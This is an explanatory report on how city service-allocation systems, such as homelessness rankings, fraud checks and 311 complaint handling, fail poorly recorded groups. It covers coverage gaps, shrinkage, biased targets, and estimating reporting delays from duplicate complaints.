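# How optimizing city services can burden the people the data misses, and how to detect it

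## How cities decide who gets help and who gets checked

An allocation system is the procedure, with or without machine learning, by which a city decides who receives a service and who gets checked. It can be as simple as a paper questionnaire and a waiting list, or it can compute a risk score from years of administrative data. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) gives the examples of homelessness agencies that rank clients by predicted vulnerability, schools that look for pupils likely to drop out, and police forces that send patrols where a model predicts more crime. In each case, there are not enough resources to meet the need, so someone has to rank people or places.

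Optimizing such a system means adjusting it to do as well as possible on some measured result, such as violations found per inspection. The measurement covers only what the city has on record, so a system can do well on average while failing people whom the records describe poorly, and this failure can't be seen from the average.

### From a broken boiler to a row in a database

If the boiler in an apartment building fails in January, the city has a record of it only if a tenant calls the complaint line or an inspector happens to visit. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) explains that researchers rarely observe incidents nobody reported, so few reports from a neighborhood may mean that it has few problems or that its residents don't call. The reporting rate is how often residents report a problem per unit of time, once the problem exists.

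Suppose a housing department wants to send inspectors to the most dangerous buildings. Its records don't measure danger directly, so an analyst picks a recorded outcome to stand in for it, such as whether an inspector issued a violation within 90 days of a complaint. This outcome is called the target. A statistical model finds which features were associated with past violations (the building's age, earlier complaints, earlier violations) and uses them to give every building a score that predicts the target. The department has the budget for 200 inspections a week, so it inspects the 200 buildings with the highest scores. The budget therefore sets the cutoff, whether or not anyone decided that level of risk was the right place to stop.

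Say our building is number 140. An inspector comes and writes up the boiler, and the landlord fixes it. The visit also creates a new violation record, which the analyst will later use to update the score.

The building next door also has a dead boiler, but its tenants have no written leases and would rather be cold than annoy the landlord, so nobody calls. The building ranks 900th, no inspector enters it, and the database gains no violation. Every step after the missing call worked as designed, yet in next year's data it looks like a building where nothing was wrong. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the records it later learns from.

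### Being missed and being wrongly picked

The software a city uses to allocate help may be nearly identical to the software it uses to decide whom to check, but the harm falls on different people. When a city rations something people want, such as housing or an inspector's visit about a broken boiler, the main concern is the people the system misses. Fraud investigations and extra police patrols are imposed whether or not people want them, so the理 main concern there is people selected without cause. Someone wrongly selected for a fraud investigation may have to produce months of bank statements or go without a benefit while an official looks into the claim.

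*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) makes the same distinction. It recommends checking for group differences in false negatives (people in need whom the program fails to reach) when a system hands out benefits, and in false positives when it is used to punish, as in denying bail. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) go further and treat false positives as harmless in fields like unemployment assistance. This is mostly reasonable. Giving an apartment to someone who could have managed without it does withhold it from someone else, but that person is already counted among the false negatives.

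Some systems are hard to classify as either help or checks, though. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) argues that giving mentoring or job support to someone who didn't need it probably does less damage than detaining them would, depending on how welcome and how restrictive the support is. A child protection investigation may rescue one child and frighten another family that did nothing wrong. The boiler inspection helps tenants but is a check on their landlord. For systems like these, an auditor has to count both the people who were wrongly selected and those who were wrongly missed.

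### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that compares what a system did with what was true. In the invented example below, a city scores 1,000 benefit claimants and investigates everyone who scores above a cutoff. The outcome is whether a claimant actually owes money back.

| | Owes money back | Owes nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 720 | 770 |
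| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group for whom the outcome is true (200 of 1,000, or 20%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag (50 of 200, or 25%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags (80 of 800, or 10%). The false positive share divides the same 80 people by everyone in the group (80 of 1,000, or 8%).

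The false positive rate and the false positive share are easy to confuse, but they can lead an audit to different conclusions. Suppose another group of 1,000 claimants includes 500 who owe money back, and the false positive rate is again 10%. The system now wrongly flags 50 people, a false positive share of 5%. An auditor who compares false positive rates correctly finds the two groups equal, while one who compares false positive shares finds, also correctly, that members of the original group are 1.6 times as likely to face a groundless investigation.

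When a program can serve only a small share of the people who need it, false negative rates can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 homeless people need supportive housing, 500 in each of two groups, and only 30 apartments are vacant. If 20 apartments go to one group and 10 to the other, the false negative rates are 96% and 98%, but the first group's chance of being housed is twice the second's, 4% versus 2%. For this reason, *Case Study* (2020), on a program offering social services to reduce repeat misdemeanors, favors comparing recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. The reasoning is that if a program can't serve everyone in need, the people it does serve should at least reflect how need is spread across groups.

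AUC measures how well a score ranks people, regardless of the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A single AUC for a whole city can hide a much worse ranking within one group.

A score is calibrated if it corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. For example, in each group, about 30 in 100 people with a score of 30% should have the outcome. In practice, analysts check this against the outcome as recorded, so a score can pass the test even when the records are skewed.

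### Four ways of being hard to see

These calculations all depend on the city knowing that people exist, having the right facts about them, knowing which groups they belong to, and having looked about equally closely at everyone, but each of these conditions fails for some people.

A man who sleeps in a doorway on Skid Row in Los Angeles, without a tent, may be missing from the records altogether. According to LAist's *LA's official homeless tally increasingly undercounts people on the streets*, the official 2025 count captured only 68% of the unsheltered population that professional counters from the research organization RAND found in three neighborhoods, and 61% on Skid Row. These percentages estimate coverage, which is the share of a group's members or problems that appears in the records a system uses.

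The shortfall appeared as rough sleepers, who are harder to count than people in tents, became a larger part of the street population. The timing suggests a link, but the lead researcher told LAist he didn't know what had gone wrong since 2023, and the counting app also had technical problems. There is clearer evidence that people who are harder to count can also have greater needs. RAND's *Los Angeles' Homelessness Strategy Needs a Next Act* (2026) describes surveys in which rough sleepers did worse than tent dwellers on 14 of 20 indicators, including physical and mental health. Most also lacked a cellphone or the documents needed for a housing placement.

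Other people are in the records, but with large errors. The VI-SPDAT, long the most widely used US tool for ranking homeless people for housing, asks people 35 questions about their own lives and scores them from 0 to 17. A woman meeting an outreach worker for the first time might not mention a psychiatric illness and score 6, when full answers would have given her 9. Her file would be wrong even though she left nothing blank. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) reports findings from Los Angeles that the tool did not accurately capture vulnerability and that White clients tended to score higher than others.

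Data can also be wrong about whose record it is. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) points out that fairness statistics routinely rely on a rarely stated assumption that data corresponds one-to-one to people. This assumption fails when, for example, two sisters share a phone.

A deaf tenant's repair requests may all be on file and accurate, but if the form has no field for disability, the records lack the group label, the characteristic an auditor needs to compare groups. Nobody can then tell whether the city serves deaf tenants well or leaves them until last. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) observe that most proposed fairness techniques need demographic data that is largely unavailable in practice.

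Analysts sometimes try to infer a missing label. For example, they can estimate race by combining surnames and addresses with census data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that even then the common measures of disparity are generally unidentifiable, meaning that the same data fits more than one answer. Surnames also can't be used to infer some other characteristics, such as deafness. Labels that arrive late cause problems too. *Bias Delayed* examines health records in which staff enter race and ethnicity after a delay that varies between groups, and finds that the delays change the disparities an auditor would report.

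A final example is a mother whom child protection workers have visited twice, finding nothing either time. The agency has a thick file on her, but most of it exists because the agency suspected her. Anyone who builds a risk score from such files can easily treat contact with the state as a sign of risk.

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies a closely related problem. In the United States, government agencies can routinely see medical claims for people on public insurance, but not for people with private insurance. If two parents receive the same mental health treatment, the one on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, has an entry in the data, while the privately insured parent has a zero. That zero usually can't be distinguished from a true record of no treatment, so the missing data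 can protect families with money.

### Why cities use scores at all

Cities need rules for deciding who gets help, most obviously because help is scarce. *Homelessness in L.A. drops for second year in a row* (Raffio, 2025) reports that the 2025 count found 72,308 homeless people in Los Angeles County. Johnston and colleagues report that the housing system has 22,266 permanent units, most of them already occupied. Some rule has to determine who gets the next vacancy, even if that rule is first come, first served.

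*Responsibilities of the Continuum of Care*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each local homelessness planning body to run a "centralized or coordinated assessment system". This is the basis of coordinated entry, in which agencies assess homeless people in a standard way and rank them for scarce housing.

HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) removed the federal housing department's guidance on whom to serve first in permanent supportive housing. Communities must still conduct assessments. In June, HUD (2026) confirmed that its coordinated entry notice remains in effect, but gave communities more freedom to set priorities.

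Human judgment is also fallible. Child protection workers often have minutes to decide whether to investigate a report. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate from California data that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. In the US county they studied, workers without a score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers adjusted for underlying risk.

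So a score is fairly judged by comparing it with the procedure it replaces. That comparison is often hard to make, because caseworkers' hunches have no recorded error rate. Grimon and Mills made it with a randomized trial of 4,681 cases. For a random set of reported families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care. For the rest, they worked as before. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in the group with the score, though the overall rate of investigation did not change. Workers with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates similar to those for other low-scoring children.

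The trial is strong evidence that a score can improve on the old procedure, partly because the researchers measured harm in hospital records rather than in the agency's own files. It is weaker evidence about equity, because although the estimated gaps in harm between groups halved, those estimates were not statistically significant at conventional levels, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The trial also doesn't support handing the decision to the software. Workers had information the model lacked and did not simply follow the scores, and the researchers' simulations suggest that workers using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

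A city can also expand screening instead of improving its score. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two options by the share of the worst-off people a system finds. They find that many current systems explain only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Around that level, under their model's assumptions, screening an extra 1% of the population finds at least as many of the worst-off as explaining an extra 1% of the variation. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers broadly support this result. The choice then depends on cost. If extra screening finds twice as many people as a better model would, it is worth up to twice the price, so a city may do better to hire another caseworker than to improve its model.

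## Why poorly measured people lose out when a system is optimized

A system can fail poorly recorded people even when nobody involved is prejudiced and the software works as designed. Their records may have too little influence on the model. Weak data may keep their scores close to the average, below the cutoff. The target may measure how visible people are as well as how much they need. A city can have one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not help with another.

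### Fewer records, less influence

To fit a model, an analyst chooses the settings that make its average error over the records, or loss, as small as possible. If the records come from two groups, A and B, this average is a weighted sum:

average loss = (A's share of records × A's loss) + (B's share of records × B's loss)

If each covered person has one record, a group's number of records is its population times its coverage. Suppose group A has 80,000 people and 90% coverage, while group B has 20,000 people and 45% coverage. The city then holds 72,000 records on A and 9,000 on B. Group B makes up 20% of the population but gets only 11% of the weight in the optimization. Collecting ten times as many records in the same way would not change these shares.

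The weights matter when the model cannot fit both groups. Suppose members of A need 10 hours of home care a week, members of B need 20, and nothing in the data tells them apart, so the model must predict the same number for everyone. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the weighted mean, 11.1 hours, which is about one hour too many for A and nearly nine too few for B. With equal coverage it would be 12 hours, so most of B's shortfall comes from being a minority and a smaller part from the missing records. If the analyst minimizes absolute error instead, the best prediction is exactly 10 hours, and group B has no influence on it.

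A model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps by diagnosis, can fit both, so each group's weight matters much less. Low weight does the most damage when the model is very simple or when the city never recorded what distinguishes the smaller group.

### How uneven coverage is

Even a national census, which tries to reach everyone, covers some groups better than others. The Census Bureau (2022) estimated the errors in the 2020 census by separately surveying a sample of households and matching the answers to census records. The table shows the net error for several groups, with undercounts as negative numbers.

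| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Children aged 0 to 4 | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |
| Whole population | +0.01% | −0.24% |

The changes for Black residents and for people on reservations are within the margin of error, but the growth in the Hispanic undercount is not. A separate estimate, based on birth and other records, puts the 2020 undercount of young children higher, at 5.4%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists Black and Hispanic residents, young children, renters and men under 50 among the groups the census has persistently undercounted since 1990.

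The 2020 census got the national total almost exactly right but undercounted some groups. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (National Academies, 2023) argues that gaps between groups matter more than the national error because governments often use the census to divide a fixed amount, such as seats in Congress or a pot of money. Missing 1% or 2% of every group could be fairer than getting the total right with large gaps between groups. At the 2020 error rates, a fund divided by census count would give Hispanic residents about 6.5% less per actual person than non-Hispanic White residents. A gap of this size matters for a budget, though it would hardly change how well a model fits.

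Coverage can be far worse for people without a home, as it was on Skid Row in 2025. The household survey leaves them out, and US cities usually count them on a single night in January.

Even a perfect one-night count would underrepresent people who are homeless only briefly. Suppose 1,000 people are homeless all year and another 12,000 for one month each, spread evenly over the year. On any given night, 2,000 people are homeless, half of them long-term. Over the whole year, 13,000 people are homeless at some point, 92% of them for only a month. A city that designs its services around the count will plan too little for short crises.

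### Weak data and high cutoffs

Now suppose that the city has a record for everyone, but some of the records contain little useful information. A good prediction then relies more on the average for similar people. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the formula for an employer who sees a job applicant's test score and wants to know the applicant's skill. Applied to need, it is:

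predicted need = (1 − r) × group average + r × measured need

r = variance of true need ÷ (variance of true need + variance of measurement error)

The number r is the measurement's reliability, the share of the variation in true need that the data explain. If r is 0.1, the prediction gives 90% of the weight to the group average and 10% to the person's own data. Statisticians call this shrinkage toward the mean. It minimizes squared error, so a competent analyst will want it.

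Shrinkage also makes predictions vary less than needs do. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √r times that of true need, where r is the share of the variation in need that the data explain. For example, two groups might have needs that follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the data explain 50% of the variation in the well-documented group and 10% in the poorly documented group, the standard deviation of predicted need is 0.71 in the first group and 0.32 in the second.

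If the budget covers only people with a predicted need above 0.9, the city selects about 10% of the well-documented group and 0.2% of the poorly documented one, although 18% of people in each group truly have a need above 0.9. The table adds an intermediate case, using the 20% that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give as typical of current systems. Its last column uses their formula for the share of the worst-off whom a system finds.

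| Variation in need explained | Standard deviation of predictions | Share of group selected | Share of people with need above 0.9 whom the system finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 10.2% | 37% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 2.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The score is calibrated in both groups, so in each group, people with a predicted need of 1 have an average true need of 1. An auditor who checks only calibration will find nothing wrong, although the false negative rate is 63% in the well-documented group and over 99% in the poorly documented one.

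When the cutoff is below the average, the poorly documented group has the advantage instead. At a cutoff of −0.9, the city would select 99.8% of that group and 90% of the well-documented group. A generous program may therefore include nearly everyone with few records. But cities usually ration help when money is short, which puts the cutoff well above the average.

In fraud checks, having little data on file can protect people from investigation if their group's average risk is low, but it can make investigation more likely if the average is high. Suppose a group's average risk score is 30 and an honest claimant's own data point to a score of 5. With r at 0.5 the predicted score is 17.5, and with r at 0.1 it is 27.5. The second score is higher only because the city knows less about the claimant.

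### From job tests to public services

Economists call this kind of reasoning statistical discrimination and often trace it to Edmund Phelps's 1972 article *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*. Phelps described employers who can't observe skill directly, so they combine a test score with what they know about the applicant's group. He mostly assumed that the test was equally noisy for Black and White workers, that skill varied more among Black workers, and that their average skill was lower, perhaps because of social disadvantage. Under these assumptions, the test predicts skill better for Black workers than for White workers.

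Aigner and Cain questioned all three assumptions. They pointed to evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They also analyzed the case where two groups have equal average skill but the test is less reliable for one of them. If employers hire everyone and pay them according to their predicted skill, both groups earn the same on average, but highly skilled workers in the poorly measured group lose and less skilled ones gain.

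This balance disappears when employers hire only applicants above a cutoff. Aigner and Cain credit the idea to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike and give the extreme case of a test that measures White applicants' skill perfectly but gives no information about Black applicants' skill. If employers hire only people with above-average predicted skill, they hire half of the White applicants and none of the Black applicants, even though the two groups are equally skilled.

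Aigner and Cain doubted that such models explain most discrimination in the labor market, partly because a large enough pay gap should encourage someone to develop a better test for the workers employers undervalue. This objection is weaker for public services, because an employer can profit from finding overlooked talent, but no rival housing department gains by finding the homeless people a city has missed. The cutoff model also fits a city with a fixed number of apartments better than it fits a labor market where wages can adjust.

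A city can collect better data itself, but waiting for it harms people who need help soon. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model a planner who observes people over time and must decide when to hand out a limited number of places. Each extra month of observation makes individual predictions more accurate, but people at high risk also drop out of the pool, for example because they lose their homes. A tenant with a 30% chance of eviction each month has only a 34% chance of still being housed after three months, compared with 94% for a neighbor with a 2% monthly risk.

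The people who remain are more alike and therefore harder to rank, so the ranking can get worse even as the predictions improve. In the model, waiting stops helping sooner when risks are more unequal. A quick, imperfect assessment may then help more people than a thorough one that comes too late.

### When the target measures visibility

Better data can't correct a target that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that what the city records depends both on how much people need and on how likely their need is to reach the records:

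recorded need = true need × chance of a record

One building has eight serious defects, and its tenants report 30% of them, while another has four, and its tenants report 90%. On average, the records will show 2.4 defects in the worse building and 3.6 in the better one. If the city relies on a model that predicts these numbers perfectly, it will still send the inspector to the wrong building. Recorded defects are the product of actual defects and the reporting rate, so both affect the ranking. If reporting rates vary more between buildings than actual defects do, in percentage terms, the ranking mostly reflects reporting rates. The city can correct for this only if it can estimate reporting rates separately.

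The best-documented case comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. The score predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims, and sicker people tend to cost more. The software did not use race as an input.

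The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The score was well calibrated for costs. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including barriers such as transportation and work, unequal treatment by doctors, and distrust.

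A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the problem. The group they enrolled was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

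The team also trained new models on the same data with different targets. When the target was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions. Each model did best on its own target. The patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model. A hospital that judged the models by cost would have chosen the cost model, which served Black patients worse.

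The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The new target cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%, compared with white patients who had the same score. This is strong evidence that changing the target can help, but it may not remove all the bias, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. The researchers also found racial gaps in blood pressure and laboratory results, which don't depend on a diagnosis but still require a visit.

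When the only available measure of an outcome is flawed, adding data to a model can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little to do with crime itself, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, since each offense there is more likely to lead to arrest. Adding neighborhood to the model therefore improves predictions of future arrest but worsens predictions of future crime. The paper proves that simple models should exclude a piece of data if, with the other data held fixed, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs.

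Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all available data and one without past costs and demographic details. At every program size, the second model selected more patients with at least three chronic diseases and more Black patients. Most cities could not run this test because it requires knowing the true outcome for at least some people. Their analysts have to rely on what they know about how the records were made.

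*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets with little data, and reports that records from 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased target in the hospital case. Such a method could help a city choose between targets such as violations and emergency repairs, but only if those outcomes have already been recorded.

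### Groups that shrink after bad service

So far the records have stayed fixed, but people who get poor service may stop using a system, and then they leave even less data behind. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this process for online services with a simple equation:

next round's users = current users × share who stay + newcomers

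The worse a model fits a group, the fewer of its members stay. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and 1,000 newcomers from each arrived every round. Small random differences made the model favor one group, more members of the other left, and the next model fitted them even worse. After 500 rounds, one group had nearly vanished from the data. Equal treatment is provably unstable when improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for another and users are quick to leave.

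City residents can't switch to another housing department, but they can stop calling theirs. The evidence for the full cycle comes from simulations, so how quickly it would run in a city is unknown.

### Optimizing for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case loss instead of the average loss. If group labels exist, an analyst can calculate the loss for each group and choose the model whose highest group loss is lowest. Their method also works without labels. For each model, it finds the reweighting of the records, within a limit, that produces the highest average loss, then selects the model for which that loss is lowest. The limit depends on a guess about the size of the smallest group that needs protection. In practice, the method ignores records with a loss below some threshold and gives extra weight to the largest losses.

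The worst-case loss is never lower than the true loss of any group at least as large as the guessed size. In the simulation, the new objective stopped the decline and held accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also tested phone-style autocomplete on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, using feedback from 1,000 people. Among users writing African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other users.

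The increase in average error is not always so small. In the home care example, the worst-case prediction is 15 hours, which is five hours wrong for everyone. Average squared error over the records rises from 9.9 to 25. Group B is much better off, but the city now gives five unneeded hours to each of the 80,000 people in group A. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to get too little care, which is not a mathematical question. Collecting the information that tells the groups apart would usually be better.

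Data errors are a more serious problem, because a mistyped record can look like a badly served person. Suppose a clerk enters 200 hours of care instead of 20. If a single record can count as a group, the worst-case prediction jumps to 105 hours, halfway between 10 and 200. Requiring a larger minimum group size limits this effect, but Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data substantially weaken their guarantee. They also advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, since the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

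The objective also mainly addresses the problem of weight. If nobody can predict a group's needs from the available data, the group's loss will be high under every model, and the method may sacrifice accuracy for other groups without helping that group much. If the target is skewed, the loss is measured against the wrong outcome. The hospital score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a worst-case objective based on cost would probably have changed it little.

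More recent work also looks for poorly served groups after a model has been built. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) presents an audit that searches for groups of people for whom predictions are off. It applies the audit to the hospital score, treating the score as a prediction of illness. The audit leaves the model unchanged and lets people decide what to do about each group. But like the worst-case objective, it needs records, and there are none for the tenants who never called about their boiler.

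## City repairs and inspections driven by complaints

When a city makes repairs in the order people report them, problems go unfixed for longer on streets where people take longer to report them. The rule may still look fair, because the city handles every report in turn. Suppose heavy branches crack over two streets on the same Monday. Somebody on the first street calls after two days, and somebody on the second calls after four. If the crew has a five-day backlog, it clears the first branch seven days after it cracked and the second after nine. If another branch cracks over the first street on Tuesday and is also reported after two days, the crew clears it before the second street's Monday branch.

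The total wait has three parts:

time from problem to repair = reporting delay + inspection delay + repair delay

A department that measures its service from report to repair leaves out the first part entirely.

Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, count more than one hundred North American cities with a 311 system, a phone line and app for non-emergency problems. Few of these cities handle problems strictly in the order they are reported. New York's parks department prioritizes more hazardous types of problem, but also incidents reported earlier or more often. The last two criteria both favor neighborhoods where people readily report problems.

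### Few problems or few calls

A neighborhood with fewer reports than another may have fewer problems, or its residents may report a smaller share of them. Researchers call the difficulty of telling these apart the benchmark problem, which also affects crime statistics.

An area may produce few reports because it has few problems or because its residents report fewer of them. Earlier studies mostly got around this ambiguity by assuming that problems are equally common everywhere, so that any difference in reports is a difference in reporting, or by using outside data to estimate how many problems each area should have. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, proves that reports alone can't separate the two explanations if the analyst discards duplicate reports of the same problem, and shows that keeping the duplicates makes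 it possible without outside data.

### What duplicate reports reveal

Several people often report the same branch, and agencies link these reports so that they don't send two crews. The first report proves that the incident exists, and it starts a clock. The clock stops when the agency inspects or works on the tree, or after a fixed maximum, which was 100 days in the main New York analysis. The analyst counts the further reports that arrive in between, adds up the counts and the observation times for all similar incidents in a neighborhood, and calculates:

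reporting rate = number of duplicates ÷ total observation time

mean delay before a first report = 1 ÷ reporting rate

The city can't observe how long an incident goes unreported, but it can estimate the average delay from the time between the first and second reports. This works if reports of an open incident arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The expected wait for the next report is then the same whenever one starts waiting, so the average wait between the first and second reports equals the average wait between the incident and the first report.

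The count must exclude the first report of each incident. Every incident in the data has one, so including it would make neighborhoods that report slowly look faster than they are. The stopping time may depend on the reports so far, for example if the agency hurries to a tree after the fifth call, but it must not depend on later reports. An analyst who always stopped counting just before the second report would find no duplicates anywhere.

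Here is an invented example with two neighborhoods.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with at least one report | 40 | 40 |
| Average observation time per incident | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total observation time | 400 days | 400 days |
| Duplicates | 80 | 20 |
| Reporting rate | 0.2 per day | 0.05 per day |
| Mean delay before a first report | 5 days | 20 days |

A fallen branch in Southside lies four times as long before anyone tells the city, but a map of incidents would show the two neighborhoods as equals. The city can also use the reporting rate to roughly estimate how many incidents it never hears about. If neighbors clear an unreported branch themselves after 30 days, the chance that nobody reports it first is e^(−30 × reporting rate), or 0.2% in Northside and 22% in Southside. Southside would then have had about 51 incidents, of which the city recorded 40.

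How fast people call depends on the incident, so Liu and colleagues estimated the rates with a regression that accounts for the type of problem and the tree's size, condition and risk. They also allowed for incidents that can draw only one report, perhaps because an inspector has marked the tree as already reported. The fitted model put 66% of incidents in this class, so the estimated delays describe only the remaining third, but a version of the model without this class gave similar results.

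### Reporting delays in New York and Chicago

The New York data consist of 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The parks department identifies duplicates only among the requests it inspects, which were 63% of the total. After removing faulty records and repeat calls by the same person, the researchers had 81,638 incidents. For Chicago, they used 949,352 requests to the transportation and water departments.

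People in some New York neighborhoods reported comparable incidents three times as fast as people in others, with downtown Manhattan far ahead of parts of Queens. The gap between borough averages was about twofold. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For tree roots damaging a sidewalk or sewer, the estimates were 111 and 221 days.

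Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates, more White residents and, above all, higher population density. It was slower in areas with more Black residents. Each association was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the White share of the population was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher, and a one-standard-deviation increase in density with a rate about 8% higher. A city that adjusted its reports for income and race alone would therefore miss much of the threefold gap. Chicago also had large differences between neighborhoods, but some demographic associations differed from New York's.

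Liu and colleagues checked their estimates of reporting delays against a storm, which breaks many trees at a known time. On August 4, 2020, Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York, and the parks department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers compared the delays their model predicted with the actual time between noon that day and each report. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. Some of this scatter is unavoidable, because how soon someone walks past a broken tree is a matter of chance. Still, the estimates are much better suited to comparing neighborhoods than to dating a single incident. The check also covers only trees that somebody reported within ten days, so it can't test the estimates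 for trees that nobody reports.

With the parks department, the team then added the estimated reporting delays to the recorded delays for inspection and repair. For the most dangerous incidents, the total delay was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. If every borough had the same total delay, Queens would get its repairs about 2.5 times as fast and Manhattan would wait about twice as long. Bronx residents reported problems quickly but the department was slow to resolve them, so slow reporting was not always the main cause of delay.

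This breakdown matters because a city can change its own schedules more easily than its residents' habits. If the department cut inspection and repair delays to one day each in Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island, their total delays would be close to Brooklyn's. Matching Manhattan would also require faster reporting, through advertising or inspections not prompted by a call. The department used the estimates in its decisions and was considering three changes: ranking incidents by when they probably occurred, spending more in neighborhoods with long reporting delays, and sending inspectors unprompted to areas where residents report little. The study does not measure whether any of this shortened the wait in Queens.

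### Problems that draw no reports

If nobody on a block reports anything, the measurement never starts and the block contributes no data. Liu and colleagues estimated a separate reporting rate for each census tract, an area with a few thousand residents. For tracts with few incidents, their model based the estimate partly on data from neighboring tracts. A housing project whose tenants never call could therefore appear to report almost as readily as the busy district next door.

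The rate is also estimated for a place and a type of problem, not for a group of people. Commuters and delivery drivers will report a branch that blocks a sidewalk in Midtown. A missing curb ramp may stop only a wheelchair user, and if that person doesn't call, perhaps nobody will. Duplicate reports reveal little about problems that only one person would notice. Estimating how many people are missing from the records takes different methods.

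The method also assumes that people report problems independently, so it doesn't work for most problems inside buildings. Tenants with bed bugs or a broken boiler talk to one another, and one may call on behalf of everyone. The method therefore can't find the building described at the start of this report, where the heating failed and nobody called.

### Heating failures without a complaint

Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, tried to estimate how common such buildings are in New York, using 1.6 million heating and hot water complaints from eight winters. City inspectors mostly visit after a complaint, so inspection records could not make up for the missing complaints.

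Their model divides the question in two. The chance that a building has a heating problem in a given winter depends on the building, including its age, its depth and whether it has a basement. The chance that a household calls about a problem depends on who lives in the neighborhood. For a building with n apartments:

chance of at least one call = 1 − (1 − chance that one household calls)^n

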